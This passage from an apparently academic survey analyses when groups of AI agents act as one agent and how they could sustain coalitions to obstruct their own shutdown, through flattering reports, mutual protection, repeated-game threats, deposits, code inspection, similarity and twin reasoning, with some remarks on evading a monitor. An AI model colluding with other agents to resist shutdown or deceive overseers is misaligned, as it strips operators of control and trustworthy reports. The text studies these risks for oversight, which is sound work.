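for every change y that ω covers, including no change at all. Here V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simpler one. In words, it makes no difference whether we change the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then make the corresponding change. If a model has several equilibria, each produces its own distribution of outcomes, and the two models must produce the same set of distributions.

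The abstraction is strong if every setting of every mechanism in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. Without this requirement, the simpler model could contain hypothetical situations that have no counterpart in the real group.

### The actor-critic puzzle

In actor-critic learning, two components can together pursue a goal that neither has individually. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate of the reward for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility increases as the squared error of that estimate decreases.

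The actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. The critic's utility depends on the state through the reward, but the critic has no such incentive either, because no path leads from its estimates to the state. The actor adapts to the critic's estimates during training, but this is a link between mechanisms, which the ordinary diagram leaves out.

Yet the system as a whole steers the state. Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and only state 1 brings a reward. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. The critic's best estimates are 0.2 and 0.9, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the two probabilities and let the critic learn the new ones, its estimates swap too and the actor chooses action 0. In the last row of the table, we instead move the reward to state 0.

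| Chance of state 1 after action 0 and action 1 | Reward in state 0 and state 1 | Critic's estimates for action 0 and action 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.9 | Action 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | Action 0 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.1 | Action 0 |

In each row, the system does what a single agent would do to maximise the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is always so in the one-step case. Their Proposition 17 states that a model with one agent, whose action affects the state and whose utility is the reward, is a strong mechanised abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic. The core of the proof is short. Write s(a) for the chance of state 1 after action a, and r(0) and r(1) for the chance of reward in each state. The critic's best estimate for action a is

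r(0)(1 − s(a)) + r(1)s(a),

which is the expected reward from that action. An actor that picks the higher estimate therefore picks the action with the higher expected reward.

The single agent in this abstraction does have an instrumental control incentive on the state. With the numbers in the first row, its expected reward is 0.9 but would fall to 0.2 if the state took the value it would have had under action 0.

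This resolves an objection that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised against causal incentive analysis. One apparently reasonable diagram of the system treats only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its surroundings. The critic then has no incentive to control the state or the reward, but the system clearly steers both. Kenton and colleagues replied that this diagram wrongly left out an agent, and that a system with two agents needed an incentive concept that captured their joint influence. They also suggested a diagram that treats the actor and critic as a single agent, as a coarser description of the same system. Jørgensen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for why the coarser diagram was accurate, and Proposition 17 supplies one.

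The result depends on the critic being accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. In the first row, the estimates differ by 0.7, so the actor still chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than 0.35. The critic must also keep learning. If someone froze its estimates at 0.2 and 0.9 before swapping the probabilities, the actor would keep choosing action 1 and the expected reward would fall to 0.2. The abstraction does not cover freezing the critic, because the critic has no counterpart in the simpler model.

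### When the sum of utilities is the wrong goal

The coalition definitions also detect the incentive of the actor and critic as a pair. The pair passes the path test because the path action → state → reward → critic's utility runs from the actor's decision to the critic's utility. But a coalition that maximised the sum of their utilities would behave differently from the real system.

Suppose that the chosen action brings a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and that the critic gives it an estimate q between 0 and 1. The sum of the two expected utilities is

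q − [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²],

where the part in brackets is the critic's expected squared error. Raising q slightly above p adds more to the actor's utility than it takes from the critic's. The sum is highest at q = p + 0.5, or at q = 1 if p is more than 0.5. With the original numbers, the coalition would choose action 1 and an estimate of 1, for a total of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An accurate estimate of 0.9 would give only 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81.

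The summed utility therefore predicts the right action but the wrong estimate, since a real critic learns to estimate 0.9. An analyst who saw only the actions could miss this, because with rewards of 0 and 1, maximising the summed utility always means choosing the action more likely to be rewarded.

With other rewards, the actions can differ too. In a constructed case, action 0 always brings a reward of 0.5, and action 1 brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing. The critic learns to estimate 0.5 and 0.55, so the actor chooses action 1. The coalition would again set its estimate at 1. Its squared error would be 0.25 with action 0, for a total utility of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and 0.45 on average with action 1, for an expected total of 0.55, so it would choose action 0. Summing the utilities adds an aversion to unpredictable rewards that the real system does not have.

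Pooling the members' utilities shows what they would do if they chose their policies together to maximise the total, whereas the abstraction shows what they do when each follows its own goal. Only the abstraction describes an actor and a critic correctly, because they never choose anything together.

### Applying the test to a coalition

We can apply the same test to the flattering-report case, in which agent A writes a report on agent B, whose stake in staying on is 10. Flattery originally lowered A's utility by 0.2 and the chance of B's shutdown by 0.4. Suppose we vary these two numbers and compare a coalition that maximises the summed utility with three versions of the pair. In the first, A and B make no deals. In the second, they negotiate afresh each time and make a deal whenever one would benefit both. In the third, B has a standing arrangement to pay A 2.1 for every flattering report,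 and both honour it.

| A's loss from flattery | Reduction in chance of shutdown | Coalition maximising the sum | No deals | New bargain each time | Standing payment of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Flattering | Plain | Flattering | Flattering |
| 3 | 0.4 | Flattering | Plain | Flattering | Plain |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | Plain | Plain | Plain | Flattering |

Only the pair that bargains afresh each time behaves like one agent whose utility is the sum of its members' utilities. The pair with a standing payment writes the same report under the original numbers, but if the numbers change, it can fail to write a flattering report when one would be worthwhile, or write one when it would not. The pair that makes no deals also behaves like one agent, but that agent wants only to save A effort and is indifferent to shutdown.

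An overseer who finds a single flattering report therefore cannot tell which kind of pair wrote it, and needs to know this to predict what the pair will do next. If flattery became harder, so that it lowered A's utility by 3 instead of 0.2, the pair with the standing payment would stop flattering, but the pair that bargains each time would not.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

Agents with identical utilities can fail the test. In the earlier example, two agents do best if both choose 1 but can get stuck choosing 0. Under best-response rationality, the detailed model produces both outcomes but the simpler model produces only the better one, so the simpler model is not a mechanised abstraction.

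Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair can pass the test under a different kind of rationality, in which a first mover picks the action that leads to the best outcome, assuming the agents around it then play best responses. Each member of the pair reasons that if it chooses 1, the other will too and both will get 2, but if it chooses 0, both will get only 1. Both therefore choose 1, as the single agent would.

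This requires a single best pair of choices. Suppose both choosing 0 also gave a utility of 2. Each agent would expect the other to match its choice, so one might choose 0 and the other 1, and both would get nothing. A single agent would never make that mistake. First movers can avoid it only if they break ties the same way, which copies of one model might do but models from different developers might not.

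A related idea in philosophy is parallel planning, which *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) contrasts with Michael Bratman's account of acting together. On Bratman's account, the members' plans are interconnected, meaning that each member's plans are partly about the other members' plans. In parallel planning, each member separately plans everyone's actions. If both agents in the example planned this way and then did their own part, both would choose 1 without predicting how the other would respond. The tie would still be a problem, because they could settle on different plans.

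Kenton and colleagues' earlier algorithm for finding agents makes the opposite error of treating two agents as one. It identifies decisions and utilities from experiments on mechanisms, and it assumes that decisions connected through a common utility belong to one agent. In one of their examples, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can learn only by watching what the person does. The two share a utility, so the algorithm wrongly reports a single agent that makes all the decisions. A test based on abstraction can avoid this mistake because it compares how the two models behave, and two agents who fail to coordinate behave differently from a single agent.

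### Ruling out a collective agent

For an overseer, it would be useful to show that a group cannot act as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result of this kind, Proposition 16. It concerns non-trivial agents, meaning those whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A decision-maker in the simpler model cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

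- The simpler model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one.
- The translation of the decision's inputs never merges two different inputs into one.
- The mechanisms behind the decision in the detailed model are independent, which means that they stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two settings in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The members' mechanisms are independent, so their policies are the same under both changes, and the same inputs lead to the same behaviour. This also holds in the simpler model because the translation keeps different inputs distinct. The supposed collective agent therefore never changes its policy.

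A constructed example shows why the translation must not merge inputs. A device follows a fixed rule and sends an alert only when a network is busy at night, but the simpler model records only whether the network is busy. If the share of busy periods that occur at night rises from 10% to 90%, the share in which the device sends an alert rises from 10% to 90% too. In the simpler model, the device seems to have adapted its policy, although only its inputs have changed.

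Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results for debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate would fail if the debaters colluded. Proposition 16 could help to rule out collusion, but its third condition is hard to interpret for language models because it is unclear whether a model's mechanism is independent. A model can read about a change in its surroundings and act differently as a result, even though its weights stay fixed once it is in use. The theorem may apply if the analyst treats what the model reads as an input to an unchanging policy, but not if the analyst treats it as part of the mechanism, which would then not be independent.

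The first choice isn't very reassuring. A group of models with fixed weights could still coordinate to avoid shutdown whenever they read that it was likely. The proposition would imply only that they had been following the same policy all along.

### Can anything count as an agent?

Every policy maximises a constant utility, so a definition based on behaviour counts even a rock as an agent for that utility, which may make the definition seem too easy to satisfy. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that the rock qualifies, but reply that attributing a constant utility to something leads to neither false nor informative predictions.

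The requirement that an agent be non-trivial excludes the rock, which never changes its policy, but it admits a hinge that stiffens in cold weather. The hinge changes how it responds to a push, and every response is optimal for a constant utility, so it counts as a non-trivial agent. A better safeguard is to check how much behaviour the attributed utility rules out. A constant utility would permit either action in all three actor-critic cases, whereas maximising the reward permits only one action in each, and the system always takes it.

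Several informative utilities can also fit the same behaviour. In the first two actor-critic cases, the system might be trying to reach state 1 or to obtain the reward, and only in the third case can the two goals be distinguished. If the analyst leaves a utility out of the model, the algorithm designed by Kenton and colleagues also misidentifies the variables that directly influence the missing utility as utilities themselves. A model of the actor-critic system without the reward could therefore make the state look like the system's goal. Before attributing a goal to a group, an analyst needs to change the group's circumstances so that rival goals would lead to different actions.

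*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions. The paper therefore defines goal-directedness in ordinary causal models. The objection also applies to mechanised abstraction, which relies on the same distinction between mechanism and ordinary variables. Kenton and colleagues suggest a partial answer based on repeated trials. A change to a mechanism persists across trials, so the agent can learn about it, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial. This works for a mouse or a system in training, but is less clear for agents that learn about changes by reading.

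### Voters and countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a one-agent model predicts a group whose members disagree. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. Each citizen therefore gains from some local pollution but loses from the total. The values of a, b and d vary from one citizen to another. The simulation changes citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might, and then calculates how much each country pollutes in equilibrium.

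In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its pollution in equilibrium is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q,

so only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. For two of the three voting methods, the researchers estimated D/B from how a country reacted when only foreigners' preferences had changed. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to predict A/B from the changes in citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline for comparison always predicted the pollution levels that had prevailed before any change.

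| Voting method | Mean error of the one-agent model | Mean error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

VCG, the payment scheme described earlier, makes a country behave exactly like one agent, so the remaining error comes from what the network failed to learn. The median vote has no such guarantee, but the one-agent model still predicts it well. Under random dictator, each country draws one citizen by lot and follows that citizen's preferences. The one-agent model does worse than the baseline in this case. A country with a known dictator acts like one agent, but its goal changes with each draw, and the network cannot predict who will be drawn.

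The result for the median vote is weaker evidence of collective agency than the error suggests. The network can set A/B separately for each country and each set of changes, using information about all 1,000 citizens. For any pollution levels, setting A/B to 2(q + (D/B)Q) makes those levels the equilibrium. A flexible enough network could therefore match any deterministic voting method, even if the countries had no stable goals. A stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the model could predict how the country reacts to changes abroad. It would also compare the one-agent model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents.

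The simulation shows that how a group decides can matter as much as what its members want. The citizens were the same under all three voting methods, but the one-agent model succeeded with two and failed with the third. By analogy, whether a group of AI agents acts as one may depend on how its designers combine the agents' outputs, and testing each agent alone would not reveal this.

The simulation contains no AI agents, and Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a possible application. Their models describe groups that have reached an equilibrium, but agents that learn at the same time may keep cycling through policies and never reach one. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) studies language models, but it measures whether the group as a whole shows a structure that its members do not show separately. A group could have such a structure without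 pursuing any goal.

### Group agency in philosophy

Philosophers have often required more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent must represent how things are and how it wants them to be, and be able to act on both. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. Quite simple machines can too. List and Pettit's standard example is a robot, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) observes that many AI systems seem to qualify immediately.

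A group can meet these conditions and still hold views that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents agree to approve a system only if it is both safe and useful. The first considers it safe but not useful, the second considers it useful but not safe, and the third considers it both. A majority then considers it safe and a majority considers it useful, but only one agent would approve it. If the group votes on all three questions, its judgements contradict one another. If it votes only on safety and usefulness and derives its decision from the results, it approves a system that two of its three members would reject. List and Pettit are known for describing and generalising this problem, called the discursive dilemma. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of their book, describes such aggregation of judgements as central to their account.

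List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some groups are literally agents. Economists and political scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. He says that if a property is indispensable for explaining something's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe the thing has it. Deep disagreement within a group does not count against its being an agent, as long as treating it as one remains indispensable.

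By this standard, many groups that cooperate are not agents. List's examples include workers on strike and villagers who provide a public good together. They act jointly, but each person still decides individually. The same would probably be true of A and B if they made a single deal over a flattering report. The pair would have an incentive to control shutdown without being a group agent in List's sense, so ruling out group agency would not rule out the incentive.

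Mechanised abstraction is close to one part of List's view. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, under which something is an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour usefully and in detail. But a description can be accurate without being indispensable. The actor-critic system behaves exactly like one agent that maximises the reward, yet anyone who knows how the actor and critic work can explain everything it does without mentioning such an agent. List's argument therefore gives less reason to call the system a real agent than Proposition 17 might seem to. An accurate prediction is enough for an overseer who wants to know whether the system will steer the state, but not for deciding whether the group itself could be responsible for what it did, since List regards moral agency as more demanding than acting on goals.

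Other philosophers deny that a group is ever an agent in addition to its members. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts List's realism with the view that groups have only aggregated agency, consisting of what their members do. List and Pettit keep part of this outlook. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of their book *Group Agency*, they hold that group agents are real and irreducible, but also that explanations of the social world must ultimately refer to individuals and their properties. The reviewer considers the tension between these claims the book's main philosophical interest.

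For AI systems, the richer account highlights features that a behavioural test can miss, such as shared records of what the group believes and wants. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form fully automated corporations whose beliefs and goals differ from those of their member agents, either by design or through markets for AI services. If such a corporation kept its goals in a shared file, an overseer could read them before the group acted on them. The actor-critic system has no such file. It pursues reward because its two components adapt to each other, and an overseer could discover this goal only by changing the components' surroundings.

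## Would the members keep to a joint plan?

A coalition's incentive shows what a group could gain if every member did its part. But even when a plan raises the group's total payoff, some member may do better by breaking it. In the default coalition, every member is assumed to keep to the plan.

People often deal with the problem by signing a contract. AI agents that agreed to obstruct their own shutdown could hardly ask a court to enforce the agreement, so they would need one that each had a reason to keep without enforcement.

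### Agreements that enforce themselves

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but several might gain by changing together. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) defines a stricter condition called strong equilibrium, in which no group of any size can make all its members better off by changing their policies while everyone else's stay the same.

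In the two-key case, each agent expects 9 if both act and 5 if neither does. Both acting is a strong equilibrium because no other outcome gives either agent more than 9. The outcome where neither acts is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both agents would gain by switching together.

Strong equilibrium may be too demanding, because it lets a joint change upset a plan even if the change would itself fall apart. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider agents who can talk freely beforehand but cannot bind themselves. For such agents, only self-enforcing agreements mean anything. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, build up the definition from small groups to large ones:

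- Any change of policy by a single agent is self-enforcing.
- A joint change by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing change that would benefit all of that smaller group.
- A plan is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing change that would benefit all its members.

With two agents, a plan passes if it is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for both. In the two-key case, the only plan that passes is for both agents to act. The switch from neither acting to both acting is self-enforcing, because neither agent would then want to back out.

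The result is similar with ten agents, of whom three must act. If nobody acts, any three agents can raise their payoffs from 5 to 9 by acting together, and none of them would then want to stop. So the outcome where nobody acts is not coalition-proof, while an outcome where exactly three act is even a strong equilibrium. But neither concept identifies which three will act.

Agents who can talk beforehand can also randomise together, which helps against an opponent. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, two players and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The two each win a penny if all three choices match and lose one otherwise. If everyone tosses a separate coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and each of the two loses half a penny on average. If the two share one toss, they match the opponent half the time and break even. This game has no coalition-proof equilibrium under the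 original definition, which doesn't allow shared randomising, but it has exactly one when the two can share a toss. The opponent could stand for a monitor that watches one of two channels, with the agents succeeding only if both use the other one.

Some groups of three have no coalition-proof plan, even with shared randomising. Moreno and Wooders give a game in which, whatever plan the three agree on, the one who does worst can join one of the others in a self-enforcing change that benefits both. Such a group might never settle on how to divide a joint gain, even a large one.

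### Mutual protection

A constructed example shows that a coalition can have a clear incentive to prevent shutdown even though its members have no reason to act on it. Each of two agents receives 10 if it keeps running, and shuts down with probability 0.5 if nobody intervenes. Each can prevent the other's shutdown, which lowers its own payoff by 1, but can't change its own chance of shutdown. For example, each might be able to vouch for the other to an operator who ignores what an agent says about itself. The expected payoffs, with agent 1's first, are as follows.

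| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 protects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| Agent 1 protects | 4, 10 | 9, 9 |

The pair does best when the agents protect each other, which gives a total utility of 18 instead of 10. The pair also has an instrumental control incentive on each agent's shutdown. If both agents protected each other but agent 2's shutdown variable took the value it would have had without agent 1's help, the total would fall from 18 to 13. Neither agent has such an incentive alone, because no path runs from its decision through either shutdown variable to its own utility.

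Yet each agent is better off by 1 if it does nothing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is no protection. Moreno and Wooders use this game, the prisoner's dilemma, to compare strong and coalition-proof equilibrium. The game has no strong equilibrium, because the pair could move from no protection to mutual protection and both gain. But no protection is coalition-proof, because that move is not self-enforcing. Each agent would then gain by withdrawing its help.

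Talking beforehand is enough in the two-key case, where each agent wants to act if it expects the other to, but not here, where an agent that fully expects protection still prefers not to give any. Jørgensen and colleagues describe first movers, which assume that other agents will play best responses to their choice. A first mover would act in the two-key case but would not protect here, because the other agent's best response is always to do nothing.

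### Repeated dealings

If the two agents meet repeatedly, each can make its future help depend on what the other has done. Under a policy called a grim trigger, an agent protects at first and keeps protecting until either agent fails to, after which it never protects again.

Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always protects receives 9 per round, worth 9/(1 − δ) in total. If it stops, it receives 10 once and 5 in every later round. Protecting is at least as good if

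9/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 9 ≥ 10 − 5δ, or δ ≥ 0.2. The threshold is the cost of protecting (1) divided by what protection is worth to the agent that receives it (5).

This is a weak requirement. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, so agents that value all rounds equally need only a 20% chance of meeting again. But they must not know which round is the last. If they did, neither would protect in that round. Nothing they did in the second-to-last round could change that, so neither would protect then either, and so on back to the first round.

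The calculation also assumes that a shutdown lasts for one round and that each agent sees what the other did. If shutdown is permanent, the threshold falls slightly, to 2/11 (about 0.18), because an agent that loses its partner's protection may lose its whole future. If instead the agents can see only which of them shut down, and both stop protecting after any shutdown, a lapse goes unnoticed half the time and the threshold rises to 1/3.

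A threat works only if the agents would carry it out. Hammond and colleagues describe subgame perfect equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats an agent would not want to carry out when the time came. The grim trigger passes this test, because once both agents have stopped protecting, neither gains by starting again alone. But the threat can still fail, because after a lapse both agents would be better off if they both ignored it and went back to 9 each. If they expect to do so, an agent loses nothing by lapsing.

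The agents can avoid this by requiring penance. After a lapse, the offender protects for one round without receiving protection, and then both protect again. The other agent receives 10 in that round, so it has no incentive to forgive early. The offender accepts 4 because refusing would gain it only 1 and delay its return to 9. This also works whenever δ is at least 0.2.

Aumann's own result concerns agents who care only about their average payoff over an endless series of rounds, so a one-time gain of 1 does not matter to them. He calls an outcome acceptable if, for every group, the agents outside it can prevent its members from all becoming better off. The payoffs from acceptable outcomes are exactly the payoffs from strong equilibria of the repeated game. Mutual protection is acceptable, because each agent can hold the other to 5 and the two cannot both get more than 9. The outcome without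 protection is not acceptable, because nobody can stop the pair from moving to 9 each. Endless repetition therefore reverses the single-round result.

Repeated interaction also changes the diagram. When agents respond to each other's past behaviour, a path runs from agent 1's choice in one round through agent 2's choice in the next to agent 1's shutdown and utility. A two-round diagram can therefore show an incentive for each agent, where a one-round diagram shows one only for the pair.

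### Payments and penalties

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes several supports for cooperation, including repetition, outside incentives that change the payoffs of a single encounter, and ways to make a conditional promise binding. In the mutual-protection case, a small penalty is enough. If each agent leaves a deposit with a third party and forfeits more than 1 for failing to protect, protecting becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does.

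The agents need something of value to deposit, perhaps a computing budget, that their operators cannot take back. The third party must be able to tell who protected whom and be willing to distribute the deposits accordingly. These requirements are demanding, especially since the operators would presumably want to stop the agreement.

In the flattering-report case, any transfer from B to A between 0.2 and 4 leaves both better off. But if B is to pay after A has sent the report, and no one enforces the payment, B will no longer have a reason to pay. A can foresee this and will write a plain report.

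Repeated dealings can sustain the bargain, and they do so more easily if B pays first. Suppose the transfer is 2.1, which splits the gain equally, and either agent ends the arrangement for good if the other cheats. If B pays afterwards, cheating saves it 2.1 now but loses it 1.9 in every later round, so it keeps paying only if its discount factor is at least 0.525. If B pays in advance, A could cheat by taking the payment and writing a plain report. That would save A only 0.2 now and lose it 1.9 in every later round, so a discount factor of about 0.1 is enough to keep A to the bargain.

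### Programs that read each other

Software agents might keep to a joint plan without payments or a shared future if they could inspect one another. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents that read each other's source code before choosing what to do. The simplest cooperative program, which the paper credits to Moshe Tennenholtz, cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. In the mutual-protection case, two copies of this program would protect each other, and an agent that altered its program to avoid protecting the other would lose its own protection. However, a harmless difference in the code would also end cooperation.

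A more flexible program is one that Critch and colleagues call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Here, it would search all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other agent will protect it. If it found one, it would protect the other agent, and otherwise it would do nothing.

Two such programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each might seem stuck waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out. The proof that they cooperate relies on a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a short proof of a statement would make the statement true, then the statement has a proof. A short proof that the two programs will cooperate would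 make them cooperate, because each would find it. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

Choosing DUPOC is therefore a best response to DUPOC. As long as its proofs are sound, DUPOC never protects an agent that will not protect it, so no program can get 10 from it, and a second DUPOC gets 9. But two programs that never protect anyone are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

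Readable code can even prevent cooperation. If two programs each cooperate unless they find proof that the other will defect, both defect. A short proof that both will defect would make them defect, so by the same theorem they do. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings first switch from this policy, which sounds friendlier than DUPOC, to a DUPOC-like one.

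The results do not depend on the programming language or on certainty about what the other program will do. In one variant, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, or 80% when q is 0.9.

The practical objections are more serious. Checking every possible proof up to a given length takes time that grows exponentially with that length. Critch and colleagues point out that the search would end almost at once if it started with the right proof, but they leave open whether two realistic implementations would cooperate on an ordinary computer. DUPOC also cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against any program too complex to analyse. An AI agent built on a neural network may be too complex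 in this way, since its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Finally, each agent must know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Otherwise, an agent could display a cooperative program, run a different one, and receive cooperation without giving any in return.

### Agents that resemble each other

An agent that cannot prove anything about another agent may still be able to tell how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that receive a measure of how much their policies differ. A natural policy is to cooperate if the difference is below some threshold and to defect otherwise.

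In the mutual-protection case, suppose both agents follow this policy and the measure never raises a false alarm. If an agent switches to never protecting, and the measure reveals the difference with probability d, it can expect 10 − 5d instead of 9. The agent gains nothing by switching if d is at least 0.2. False alarms raise this threshold to 0.28 if each agent wrongly sees a difference 10% of the time.

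One of the paper's lemmas implies that both agents have to take part in this. If either behaves in equilibrium just as it would towards a dissimilar agent, the outcome is also an equilibrium of the original game, which in the mutual-protection case means that neither agent protects the other.

This kind of cooperation requires much less than a proof, but the measure of similarity has to detect the differences that affect whether the agents cooperate. Two agents running on the same model can behave quite differently because of their instructions. An agent could also try to resemble its partner in every respect the partner checks, and then withhold its help.

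*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, and it defines an equilibrium that accounts for similarity. An agent considering a change of policy assumes that each other agent will make the same change with some probability b. A plan is a similarity equilibrium if, on this assumption, no agent expects to gain by changing its policy.

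When both agents protect each other, an agent that considers stopping expects 5 if the other also stops and 10 if the other continues, or 10 − 5b on average. Mutual protection is therefore a similarity equilibrium if b is at least 0.2. When neither agent protects the other, an agent that considers protecting expects 4 + 5b. This exceeds 5 when b is above 0.2, so no protection is then no longer a similarity equilibrium.

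Similarity does not always lead to a stable plan. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proves that one symmetric two-player game has no equilibrium of this kind in which both players have the same b, for any b strictly between 0 and 1. It also proves that when every agent is very likely to join a change, an equilibrium cannot leave anyone much worse off than if they all switched to some other common policy. This guarantee weakens as groups grow. If each of nine other agents joins independently with probability 0.9, all nine join only about 39% of the time.

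### Does a copy have a reason to protect its twin?

Identical copies of a program can make the same choice without communicating, because the same calculation on the same input gives the same answer. Copies of a language model may choose differently, since they may see different text and usually pick their words partly at random. But their choices can still be closely related, because the copies share the same weights.

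Suppose two copies face the mutual-protection case once, with no deposits, and cannot inspect each other. Philosophers disagree about whether the resemblance gives either copy a reason to protect the other. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, treating the action itself as evidence about the world. If the copies choose alike with probability r, a copy that protects can expect 9r + 4(1 − r) = 4 + 5r, and a copy that does nothing can expect 5r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 5r. Protecting is better if r is above 0.6. With perfect copies (r = 1), protecting yields 9 and doing nothing yields 5.

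Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. One copy's choice does not influence the other's, so the other copy protects with the same probability p either way. A copy that protects can expect 4 + 5p, and one that does nothing can expect 5 + 5p. Doing nothing is therefore better by 1, however similar the copies are.

One objection to the causal theory is that two copies that follow it get 5 each, while two that follow the evidential theory get 9 each. Defenders of the causal theory reply that each causal copy did the best it could, because the other copy was going to do nothing and protecting would have left it with 4.

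The usual objection to the evidential theory is that it doesn't distinguish between causing something good and getting evidence of it. Suppose that a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. By evidential reasoning, it seems people should not smoke, even though stopping would not change their genes. Some evidential theorists reply that people who already know how much they like cigarettes learn nothing more about their genes from deciding to smoke. But the same reply weakens the case for protecting a twin, because a copy that already knows what its weights incline it to do may learn little more about its twin by doing it.

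In a causal diagram, the shared weights are a common cause, with an arrow to each copy's choice. Observing one choice gives evidence about the other, but intervening on one does not change the other. The instrumental control incentive is defined by interventions, so it matches causal decision theory here. An analyst who checked each copy alone would find no such incentive, even if both copies used evidential decision theory and would protect each other. Jørgensen and colleagues list how different decision theories affect collective agency as a question for future work.

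On either theory, a developer who wanted both copies to keep running would do better to give them a policy of protecting each other, because the developer's choice of weights influences both. Training that rewards copies for their joint results could favour the same policy without anyone intending it. The copies would then protect each other whichever theory is right about what a single copy has reason to do.

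## How can an overseer remove or weaken a coalition's incentive?

A coalition has an incentive to control shutdown only if its members can influence shutdown and have a stake in it, and it acts on the incentive only if they cooperate. An overseer can try to reduce their influence, their stake or their cooperation. We return to two earlier cases to compare these options. In the report case, agent A can flatter agent B in a report to the operator. In the two-key case, two agents can prevent shutdown only by acting together. The calculations for both cases are constructed examples.

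### Influence, stakes and transfers

Suppose the operator stops using A's report, so the chance of shutdown stays at 0.5 whatever A writes. This removes the path from the report to shutdown, and therefore the pair's instrumental control incentive. But the pair's value of control rises from 1.2 to 5, because the pair can now get at most 6 and would get 11 if it could set S. The pair would still do better if B stayed on, and would regain the incentive if either agent could influence the decision in another way.

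The operator also loses whatever it learned from honest reports. Relying on the report less, without ignoring it, achieves little because flattery takes so little effort. Flattery originally changed the chance of shutdown by 0.4, and it remains worthwhile for the pair unless that change falls below 0.02 (A's loss of 0.2 divided by B's stake of 10).

The overseer could instead give B the same payoff whether or not B shuts down. B's stake is then zero, so the pair has neither an instrumental control incentive nor any value of control. But the risk of shutdown may have been B's reason to work well. Suppose careful work lowers B's payoff by 1 and cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.2. With a stake of 10, B gains 3 from the lower risk, so it works carefully. If the overseer removes the stake, careful work only lowers B's payoff, so B stops doing it.

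The overseer could reward careful work directly. But if it judges B's work by reading A's report, the pair's incentive shifts to influencing that judgement, which is an oversight variable. To avoid this, the overseer needs evidence about B's work that neither agent supplies.

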